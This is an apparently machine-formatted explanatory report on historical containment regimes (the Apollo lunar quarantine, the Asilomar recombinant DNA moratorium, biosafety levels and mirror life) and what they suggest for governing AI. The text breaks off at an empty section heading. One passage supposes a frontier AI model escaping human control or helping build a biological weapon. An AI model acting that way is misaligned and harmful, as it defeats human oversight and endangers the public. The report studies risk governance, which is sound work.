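# Historical quarantine and containment regimes and their lessons for biotechnology and AI

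## What containment regimes are, and the three examined here

A containment regime is a set of barriers, rules and institutions meant to keep a possible hazard from reaching the outside world. The hazard may be a microbe, a new kind of organism or, in more recent proposals, a computer program. Governments and scientists have set up several such regimes since the Second World War, and three come up often in arguments about controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI): NASA's quarantine of the first crews to return from the Moon, biologists' 1974 pause on some genetic engineering experiments, and the graded biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

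Ordinary safety regulation mostly follows accidents. After boilers burst or a drug injures patients, a regulator writes rules based on what happened, watches whether injuries fall, and adjusts the rules. The founders of a containment regime have no accident record to work from, because they act before anyone has shown that the hazard is real. They also fear that a single failure could be irreversible. Nobody can recall an organism once it is reproducing in the open, so they cannot wait for the first accident and learn from it.

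This means acting on very small probabilities. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001) recounts that George Mueller, who ran NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing deadly material back from the Moon was one in a hundred million. If that material would have killed all of the roughly 3.4 billion people then alive, his estimate implies 34 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. That is a small number, but governments do regulate risks of that size. The estimate was rough, though. Without any new measurements, Mueller told a later hearing that year that the chance was one in a billion, which cuts the expected deaths to about three.

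In this report, quarantine means keeping people or things apart for a set time until someone judges them safe. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, whether voluntary or imposed by an authority. Where the work goes ahead, physical containment relies on rooms, airflow, filters, cabinets and working practices, while biological containment relies on weakened host organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. A breach is any failure of a barrier, whether or not harm follows.

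Biologists still use these tools. Writing in the journal *Science* in December 2024, a group of them urged their own field never to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in every known living thing. Nobody had made one. The moratorium was still holding in May 2026, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

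### The three cases

The Apollo quarantine ran from 1969 to 1971. In 1960 and again in 1962, a board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned NASA that a returning spacecraft could carry organisms from another world to Earth, which came to be called back contamination. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, and NASA took little notice until Congress and other federal agencies began asking questions. From 1966 an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (the Interagency Committee) oversaw NASA's quarantine plans, and NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to hold crews and samples behind a biological barrier. The Apollo 11 astronauts landed in the Pacific on 24 July 1969 and stayed in quarantine until 11 August, three weeks after their first contact with lunar dust. According to Carter, the laboratory found no harmful organism in any sample, and crew quarantine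 ended after Apollo 14.

The second case concerns recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s biologists could put such DNA into bacteria, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee published a letter calling for a pause in certain experiments. An international meeting discussed the risks at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait; the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists both. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued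 the NIH Guidelines, its rules for recombinant DNA research. Within a few years experience had persuaded researchers that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Biosafety levels developed more slowly, and out of secret work. On 18 April 1955, fourteen representatives of the US Army's three biological warfare laboratories met at Camp Detrick, Maryland, to discuss safety. According to Barbeito and Kruse's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, only people with secret clearances could attend, and the organisers did not plan unclassified sessions for outsiders until 1957. Civilian agencies adopted much of what the Army had learned. In 1974 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sorted human pathogens into four classes of hazard, and the NIH Guidelines of 1976 described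 four levels of physical containment. The CDC drew on both for its 1984 manual, *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories*, which set out the four biosafety levels (BSL) still in use. Each level is a graded set of practices, equipment and building features. BSL-1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and BSL-4 is for exotic agents that threaten life, spread through the air and have no treatment. The manual was advisory, as is its current version, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*.

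Of the three, the biosafety levels fit the definition least neatly, because a good part of the system is ordinary safety regulation based on a record of sick laboratory workers. Four surveys together counted 4,079 laboratory infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, according to the introduction to the federal manual reproduced in UNC's *Biological Safety Manual*. These infections rarely spread outside the laboratory. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) reprints a finding that 109 infections among CDC laboratory workers between 1947 and 1973 led to no known case among their families or other contacts. The rare exceptions elsewhere included three people in England who caught smallpox in two outbreaks that began in laboratories. The sealed rooms and treated exhaust air of BSL-4 are meant to prevent an epidemic, although the record contains none, and here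 the comparison with Apollo and Asilomar is much closer.

### The working parts

A Moon programme, a professional agreement and a laboratory manual do not look much alike. Taken apart, though, each turns out to need the same six things:

- A hazard judgement: somebody decides what might do harm, and how badly, before there is a case of harm to examine.
- Barriers, which keep the hazard in. They include walls and filters, waiting periods and weakened organisms.
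- Someone able to stop work, so that a launch or an experiment does not go ahead when the barriers are not ready.
- Enforcement, which makes breaking the rules costly. NIH can withhold grants, and US law restricts the possession of certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents, to registered laboratories.
- Insiders' incentives, meaning the reasons that people behind the barrier have to keep the rules or to get round them: their own health, a deadline, a career.
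- A way to relax the rules as evidence comes in, without which a mistaken first guess becomes permanent.

Strength in one part of a containment regime does not make up for weakness in another. Staff who think the hazard is imaginary will be careless even with a very good filter, and a committee with the legal power to halt a mission may be unwilling to use it.

### Why AI policy took an interest

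A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build these models, train very large neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other data until the networks can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The developers do not program each ability separately, so they have to test a trained model to find out what it can do, and the tests can miss things. The worst outcomes that people fear, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, have not happened, but some might be irreversible. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA faced a similar situation in 1974.

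People in AI policy noticed the parallel with biotechnology early. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose genetic engineering as one of four technologies to study, largely because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and scientists had managed them. Some had called for a moratorium on certain kinds of AI research, modelled on earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels.

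Writers draw on the precedents for different purposes. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, turned to Asilomar for help with a collective action problem, in which some AI leaders say they want to slow down but none wants to do it alone. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) draws on the example of a board of ordinary residents that reviewed recombinant DNA work for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Vermeer is more guarded and finds none of the four histories a perfect match, partly because governments have had far more success in controlling physical things than non-physical ones. Bacteria and the specialised chips that run AI models are physical, but a trained model is a file.

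### What a harmless outcome can prove

The Moon was sterile, and the organisms that biologists feared in 1974 did not appear. These outcomes do not show that either regime worked. Because the Moon was sterile, the result would have been the same without a quarantine.

A little probability shows how weak the evidence is. Let *h* be the chance that the hazard is real, and *q* the chance that a real hazard gets past a bad barrier and does harm. Suppose that a good barrier always holds, and that the quality of the barrier has no bearing on whether the hazard exists. With a good barrier, the chance of seeing no harm is 1. With a bad barrier it is 1 − *hq*. A harmless outcome therefore favours "the barrier was good" over "the barrier was bad" by a factor of

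1 / (1 − *hq*).

With Mueller's figure of one in a hundred million for *h*, and *q* at its maximum of 1, the factor is about 1.00000001. Someone who gave the quarantine even odds of working before Apollo 11 flew should have given it the same odds afterwards, to seven decimal places. If the hazard had had a 50% probability, the factor would have been 2, and a safe return would have been useful evidence that the quarantine worked. A clean record is weaker evidence that the barriers work when the hazard was less likely to begin with.

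The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) examined the Apollo barriers to draw lessons for bringing samples back from Mars. It concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure", since any lethal microbes in the lunar material would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. The historian Degroot (2023) reached much the same view from the archives. Scoles's *Cosmic luck* quotes a study as saying that the quarantine passed for a success "only because it was not needed".

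Critics of the quarantine can misread the outcome too. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's mission control, called the programme "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". He may be right, but the sterile samples do not prove it, because nobody had any samples when Congress voted the money in 1966. A fair verdict depends on the odds and the stakes as people could know them then, and on how far the barriers could have improved the odds. Apollo does badly on the last point. If the National Research Council is right about the Pacific, NASA got very little protection from the full quarantine it paid for.

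Recombinant DNA research went years without an outbreak, which might mean that the organisms were harmless or that the barriers held. The absence of outbreaks can't show which explanation is right as long as the work stays behind barriers. The scientists at Asilomar partly recognized this problem. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* states that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and calls for research on the question. Relaxing the rules gradually also supplies some of the missing evidence, since each step makes it slightly more likely that a dangerous organism, if there is one, will be detected.

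Barriers can be tested without the hazard they are meant to contain. At Fort Detrick (Camp Detrick until 1956), a dropped glass dish once infected five people with tularemia, a bacterial disease. Barbeito and Kruse report that safety staff re-enacted the accident with 20 glass dishes carrying a stand-in bacterium that they regarded as harmless, and their air samplers detected it 70 feet away in a hallway. Plastic dishes released less of it into the air, so the laboratories switched to plastic.

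The biosafety levels also have infection counts as evidence, which the Apollo quarantine lacks, but these counts are hard to interpret. A search of the world's literature found 1,267 laboratory infections with symptoms and 22 deaths in the 20 years after the surveys that ended in 1978, well below the earlier totals. Better equipment and training may explain the drop. But many laboratories had never reported their cases, according to the text in UNC's manual, and nobody can calculate a rate from either total without knowing how many people were at risk.

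## How an unproven hazard came to require containment

The designers of the biosafety levels had patchy infection counts to start from, but people who worried about lunar organisms had no cases to count. When a NASA working group recommended in 1959 that the first crew to land on the Moon should bring back samples, none of its scientists suggested that the samples might be dangerous, according to Carter. Seven years later, although no one had found any sign of life on the Moon in the meantime, Congress paid for a laboratory to quarantine them.

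### The Moon

Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, started from the opposite worry. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ray traces it to a 1957 conversation with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane about whether the Soviet Union might explode a nuclear weapon on the Moon. The blast would have scattered radioactive material over ground that might preserve traces of how life began. Lederberg pressed the National Academy of Sciences to oppose anything in space that would permanently close off research. An international committee that met in May 1958 also mainly wanted to protect other worlds from Earth's microbes. Its members discussed the danger to Earth but did not think it serious. But people who take lunar life seriously enough to protect it are likely to wonder what it might do on Earth, and by 1959 a group of West Coast scientists was raising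 both concerns.

The Academy's Space Science Board, which Lederberg had helped to shape, issued the 1960 and 1962 warnings to NASA. The board argued that alien organisms could be disastrous, so NASA should quarantine crews and samples and make the risk as small as possible, though it did not say that lunar life was likely. Carl Sagan, then a little-known astronomer, reasoned the same way. He admitted that the chances were extremely slim, but warned that lunar microbes might "multiply explosively" once they reached Earth. Apollo Explorer's history of the programme, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, attributes NASA's slow response partly to how remote the danger seemed and partly to the fact that nobody on the agency's staff spoke for the life sciences.

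Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine asked about the threat at a budget hearing in April 1963. Ray could not establish what prompted her question. NASA officials promised her studies but added that early flights did not obviously present a hazard. Her question did not immediately change the engineering. In February 1964, staff in Houston proposed a clean room about ten feet square to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth.

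A conference on 29–30 July 1964 had more effect, largely because of who attended. The Space Science Board invited the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture, the Army and others to discuss the hazards of back contamination. The roughly 30 attendees agreed unanimously that precautions were needed, which Ray thinks unsurprising given the event's title. They concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that a failure to find any would not prove its absence. An anonymous reader in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside the sentence about negative evidence on one copy of the conference report. The attendees also concluded that astronauts should spend at least three weeks in isolation.

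The reader had a point, because no amount of evidence can dismiss a hazard that counts until someone proves it absent. Even so, that standard settled the matter. In September 1965 Elbert King, a NASA geologist, told health officials that the lunar surface was about as sterile an environment as anyone could design, a waterless vacuum exposed to intense ultraviolet light and severe temperature swings. James Goddard, who ran what is now the CDC, asked whether anyone could be certain that no microbe survived in some sheltered spot. Nobody could, and Goddard insisted on a strict quarantine, even if it cost $50 million. The Public Health Service had the legal powers to back him.

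By the time Congress considered the laboratory in 1966, its members were arguing about whether NASA needed a new building and where to put it. Representative James Fulton of Pennsylvania, the main opponent, thought that existing laboratories could do the job and that NASA was concentrating too much in Houston. Nobody on the committee wanted to go on record against protecting the Earth. The House passed NASA's authorization bill by 349 votes to 10 on 3 May, and in August both chambers approved $8.1 million for the laboratory, a million less than NASA had asked for. The House vote is weak evidence of members' views on lunar germs, because the bill covered NASA's whole budget of about $5 billion, of which the laboratory made up less than 0.2%.

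### What Mueller's odds leave out

George Mueller gave Congress his odds of one in a hundred million, and later one in a billion, after NASA had accepted the quarantine. He attributed both figures to biologists. If deadly lunar material would have killed all of the about 3.6 billion people alive when the first crew returned in 1969, the expected deaths would be 36 at the first odds and 3.6 at the second.

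If the $8.1 million laboratory would have removed the whole risk, it cost $225,000 for each expected death prevented on Mueller's first estimate and $2.25 million on his second. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1966, so those figures are over $2 million and over $20 million in today's money. US agencies now typically value a prevented death at a little more than $10 million. By that standard, the laboratory was well worth its cost on the estimate Mueller gave at one hearing, but not on the estimate he gave at the other.

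That alone is a reason not to rely on the calculation, which also counts only people alive at the time. If another 100 billion people would otherwise have been born, counting them adds 1,000 lives to the expected loss at the higher probability. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters. The Department of Agriculture was worried about plants, and a lunar organism could have ruined harvests without infecting anyone.

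The most serious omission is the chance that the estimate was badly wrong. If the biologists' reasoning had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bad mistake, and the true odds in that case were one in ten thousand, this possibility would add 0.001 × 0.0001 × 3.6 billion, or 360 expected deaths, ten times the original total. Nobody had samples from the Moon to check the reasoning against, so a one-in-a-thousand allowance for error was not excessive. When a probability is this small and nobody has measured it, most of the expected loss can come from the chance that the estimate is wrong.

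The same calculation can exaggerate the case for a quarantine because it is based on barriers that stop every organism. If they would have stopped only one in ten, the benefit is a tenth as large.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, beginning with one planned experiment. The laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours in laboratory animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in the summer of 1971, and the cancer researcher Robert Pollack objected. Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into people. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that part of the plan. In 1972 he and his colleagues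 put bacterial genes into SV40 instead.

The following year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method, which used a single enzyme to cut and join genes from different bacteria. Berg said that it "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists at other laboratories began telephoning him for materials, and when he asked about the dangers of their planned experiments, some had not considered them at all.

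In June 1973 participants at a Gordon Research Conference heard about the new method and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which *Science* published in September, the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the hazard. The Academy asked Berg to lead it.

His committee's letter appeared in July 1974 with eleven signatures, among them those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

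- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The letter asked colleagues only to think hard before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Its signers could not point to anybody who had fallen ill. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside some of his own polio research and later said that "ignorance led to fear". Nobody knew what would prevent the new organisms from doing harm.

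Laboratories around the world complied, some officially and some informally. The request was narrow and came with a promise of an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists were giving up some experiments for only months. Watson had suggested the meeting partly to keep the delay short, but by the time it opened he regretted signing the request.

### How Asilomar reached agreement

The Asilomar meeting had 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. The organisers mostly invited people who were doing the research or thinking of doing it. Small working groups had met beforehand to choose speakers and draft recommendations, according to Berg and colleagues, but the participants still could not agree on which experiments were dangerous or what level of risk was tolerable. Watson wanted the moratorium lifted whether or not there were guidelines.

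On the last night, a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an accident injured someone. Berg later recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". Alexander Capron, a law professor, also told the participants that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron remembers the lawyers also warning that less informed and less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead.

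The organisers drafted a provisional statement late into the night. In the morning the participants debated it section by section, proposed amendments and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority backed the central recommendation, to resume most of the work behind barriers. The organisers then revised the statement to reflect the votes, and by the next day an NIH advisory committee had adopted interim rules based on it.

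The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), says that the meeting did not begin to establish guidelines until the lawyers raised liability and leaks. Berg and his fellow organisers gave some of the credit to unscheduled workshops, held in the participants' free time, on designing safer bacteria and viruses. These explanations are compatible, because the scientists could agree on using weakened bacteria while the lawyers gave them a reason to do so before they went home. But the order of events fits Campos's account well, and it suggests that the risk of personal financial loss did more to end the deadlock than the danger to the public.

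### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, because a cell cannot flip its molecules one at a time and keep working, but scientists might be able to build one.

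Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but little followed. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. John Glass, one of the participants, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. That year Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme on catastrophic biological risks, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who later also studied the dangers of mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, hoping for the same, consulted other specialists. By early 2024 a growing group was trying, without success, to refute the idea that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

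The group's warning in *Science* that December came with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue in several steps that a mirror bacterium could survive and spread outside the laboratory:

- It could find food. Some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them.
- It would have few enemies. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.
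- Immune systems might miss it. They recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies.
- Nobody could get it back. Drugs might protect some patients, but no one could treat every forest, farm and ocean.

A mirror bacterium would probably divide slowly, since many common nutrients would be the wrong shape for it. The fear is that its population could still grow because its death rate would fall further than its birth rate. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, write that it would not need toxins or any special ability to invade the body, because bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut. As a rough guide to what might follow, they point to two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system. At least 40% of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment,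 and mirror bacteria would probably evade more parts of the immune system than either disorder disables.

Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even behind barriers. This is a much stronger demand than the one at Asilomar. Scientists could design a bacterium to depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could remove that dependence. High-containment laboratories have accidents. The benefits also look small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

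The best-developed objections come from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. Zhu (2025) argues that mirror organisms are too remote to justify restricting basic research. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and it has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins. Nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell from parts, even from ordinary molecules. Zhu proposes treating the first ordinary cell built this way as a checkpoint, after which there would still be time to write rules.

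This objection is more to early restrictions than to the hazard. Adamala and colleagues themselves put the capability at least a decade away. The checkpoint would work if the step from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one is as slow as Zhu expects. If many laboratories already have good mirror components by that checkpoint, the remaining time could be short. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists AI among the things bringing mirror life closer.

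Zhu also argues that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins. Cooper and Sweere accept that some immune defences do not depend on handedness. These can compensate for failed defences if they operate in parallel, but if each defence depends on the one before it, a single failure can disable the whole chain. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that the mirror-bacteria scenario ranks at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

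The comparison with witches fails here because researchers can study the danger without making a mirror organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. Those experiments will not settle how a mirror organism would behave in the wild, but they could make the danger look much smaller or much larger. King and Goddard had no such experiment available in 1965.

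As of late 2026 the restraint is voluntary. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before the technology arrives. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, with government regulation to follow. In October 2026 The Straits Times was still arguing for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

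Scientists disagree about where research towards mirror cells should stop. Kate Adamala, who once shared a grant to work towards such cells, would stop before building mirror ribosomes. Zhu wants to build them because they could speed up the search for new drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard mirror ribosomes as a red line, but it does not adopt that position.

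### Evidence and official action

The strength of the evidence does not explain how officials responded. The case against lunar samples was the weakest, resting on little more than the fact that nobody could prove them harmless, yet the federal government put up a building for them and made quarantine compulsory. Biologists in 1974 knew that SV40 could cause tumours and that *E. coli* lived in people, but not what combining the two would do. The warning about mirror life draws on decades of experiments with mirror molecules, and has so far led only to recommendations.

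Asking who had the most to lose by speaking up does not help much either. The lunar quarantine that biologists wanted would burden engineers, who would have to redesign the recovery at sea, and geologists, who would have to wait for their rocks. Cohen and Boyer, by contrast, asked for a pause in work they had made possible, and Glass came to think that his own research of the past 20 years might be contributing to a catastrophe. People who warn against their own interests deserve a closer hearing. The mirror-life group's main weakness here is that a foundation looking for catastrophic risks helped to start the inquiry, and such a search is likely to turn up frightening possibilities whether or not they are real. Asking outside specialists to refute the idea was a sensible response.

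Practical circumstances explain more of why containment was required. NASA had a landing date, and the Public Health Service already had a duty to keep disease out of the country. Once Goddard had asked his question, any official who let the astronauts in without quarantine would have been responsible for the result. The laboratory also cost only a tiny share of the Apollo budget. NIH could move quickly in 1975 because it paid for much of the research and the scientists had asked for rules.

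No date is set for creating mirror life, and no single agency funds the work or controls the border it would cross. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so scientists would currently give up very little by promising not to make them. Zhu's laboratory, however, would have to abandon a project it has been working on for a decade if it promised not to make mirror ribosomes.

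## How barriers are matched to hazard

The Asilomar participants also had to decide how strong the barriers around recombinant DNA work should be. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that scientists plan for it when they design an experiment. Requiring a laboratory with airlocks and showers for every experiment would have ended much of the research, because such laboratories are expensive and slow to work in, but having no requirement would have left the most worrying work on an open bench.

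### The Asilomar scale

The participants defined four classes of risk, and each class added precautions to the one before:

- Minimal risk called for the habits of an ordinary clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats, not eating, and disinfecting contaminated material promptly.
- Low risk added a ban on sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, which was then common. Only laboratory staff could enter, and they used safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols (fine airborne droplets).
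- Moderate risk added gloves, air pressure low enough to draw air into the room, and bacteria with a reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- High risk meant airlocks, showers, treatment of all air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory.

"Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1975) sorted experiments mainly by where the DNA came from. Combining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature was usually classed as minimal risk, and combining DNA from bacteria that don't was classed as at least low risk. DNA from mammals and birds called for moderate precautions because it was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only low-risk facilities, with the safest bacteria available.

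Three kinds of experiment were too dangerous for any of the four classes: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. NIH later adopted a similar list. Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the strictest barriers might well contain such organisms, but the possible damage if they failed was too great. Some hazards are therefore too great to match with any barrier, and the scientists who oppose making mirror bacteria even behind barriers think mirror bacteria are one of them.

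The participants expected weakened bacteria to contribute more to safety than rooms and filters. At the meeting the geneticist Roy Curtiss offered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. Such a strain would still be a barrier if somebody left a door open. Laboratories that used weakened bacteria might be able to relax some of their physical containment, but only after rigorous tests of the bacteria.

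### The NIH levels of 1976

The NIH Guidelines applied these ideas by assigning each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a P number for physical containment and an EK number for biological containment.

The levels P1 to P4 roughly followed Asilomar's four classes. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P4 was a sealed building or zone, and the United States had only a few. NIH stopped at four levels because nobody could estimate the hazards accurately enough to justify more. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the committee that wrote the Guidelines admitted that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but could not be known because most of the necessary data did not exist.

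EK stands for *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had studied for decades. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 carrying the foreign DNA on a vector, a piece of DNA that the bacterium copies. The vector was often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that rarely moves between bacteria. When researchers fed K-12 to people and calves, it usually passed through without settling in the gut, but some came out alive and could have passed its plasmids to other bacteria on the way. The Guidelines advised people taking antibiotics to avoid the work, because K-12 might settle more easily in a gut that had lost its normal bacteria.

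For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the vector until no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA in a test that imitated the natural environment, either by surviving or by passing the DNA to another microbe. NIH chose this figure because laboratories could realistically measure it, according to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. NIH did not base the figure on how many escaped bacteria would be dangerous.

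The number of survivors the limit allows depends on how many bacteria escape. If a worker swallows 1,000 bacteria that just meet the limit, the chance that at least one propagates the foreign DNA is about one in 100,000. Ten litres of dense culture contain roughly ten trillion bacteria, for which the same limit would allow about 100,000 survivors. This is a good reason to treat large-scale work separately, as both Asilomar and NIH did.

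Curtiss's results show why the scientists at Asilomar had insisted on testing. His group disabled genes that the bacteria needed to build their cell walls, so the bacteria depended on a nutrient supplied in the laboratory. Some still survived passage through a rat's gut because they were making colanic acid, a slimy substance that let them live without proper walls. The group then blocked the production of colanic acid and found no survivors.

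EK3 bacteria had to meet the EK2 standard and then pass tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, NIH had certified a few combinations of bacteria and vectors as EK2, but nobody had submitted one for EK3.

Suppose a biologist at that time wanted to isolate a human gene. She would cut all the DNA from some human tissue into fragments, join them to plasmids and put them into *E. coli*. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment, and she would not know what most of the fragments did. The Guidelines put DNA from primates, including humans, in the strictest class because a fragment might be active in the human body or contain a hidden virus. They allowed her to use P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, but no EK3 bacteria were available, so she would need one of the few P4 laboratories.

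The requirement would drop to P3 with EK2 if the researcher took the DNA from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain viruses. Once she had isolated the bacteria carrying her gene and shown that they contained no harmful genes, she could continue at P2 with EK1. Today most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 is exempt from the NIH Guidelines, unless the DNA comes from the more dangerous microbes, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

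Some critics thought *E. coli* was the wrong organism, including Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who wanted to use microbes that do not live in people or animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* so well that it was the best candidate for a safe host, and that people could imagine equally frightening accidents with any other organism. Curtiss's results give both some support. Even a familiar bacterium had an unexpected way to survive, but his group could find and block that route partly because they knew its genetics so well.

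### The four biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle known microbes use a similar scale of four biosafety levels. The table gives the usual arrangements, and each level includes the basic practices of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical agents | Practices and cabinets | Air | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains, such as *E. coli* K-12 | Lab coats, hand washing, work on open benches | No special ventilation | Staff decontaminate cultures before disposal |
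| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, measles virus | Restricted entry; a safety cabinet for work that makes aerosols | No special airflow | Staff have an autoclave (a steam steriliser) or similar equipment |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All work with open cultures in a cabinet; entry through two sets of doors | Air flows inward and does not recirculate to other rooms | Staff decontaminate all waste, preferably inside the laboratory |
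| BSL-4 | Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses | A gas-tight cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply; a shower on the way out | A dedicated system filters air on its way in and out | Staff sterilise everything that leaves, including water from the drains |

The cabinets come in three classes. A Class I cabinet has an open front, and a fan draws air in past the worker, carrying aerosols away from the worker's face. In 1976, NIH specified an air speed of 75 feet a minute, about a quarter of walking pace. A Class II cabinet also blows filtered air over the sample to keep it clean. A Class III cabinet is a sealed box with built-in rubber gloves. Its fan keeps the pressure inside at least half an inch of water (about a thousandth of normal air pressure) below that of the room, which is enough to make air flow inward through a small leak.

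Engineers typically keep the air pressure in a BSL-3 laboratory lower than in its airlock, and the pressure in the airlock lower than in the corridor, according to Engineered Systems' *Maintaining Proper Pressure Cascades Are Crucial to Contain Laboratory Contaminants*. When someone opens a door, air should then flow towards the microbes.

At BSL-4, exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, one after the other, according to ACHR News' *How to Evaluate an Existing BSL-3 Biocontainment Laboratory*. A HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of test particles, so up to three in 10,000 get through. Two filters would let through about nine in 100 million, if the second works as well as the first and no fault affects both.

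### Risk groups and the WHO change

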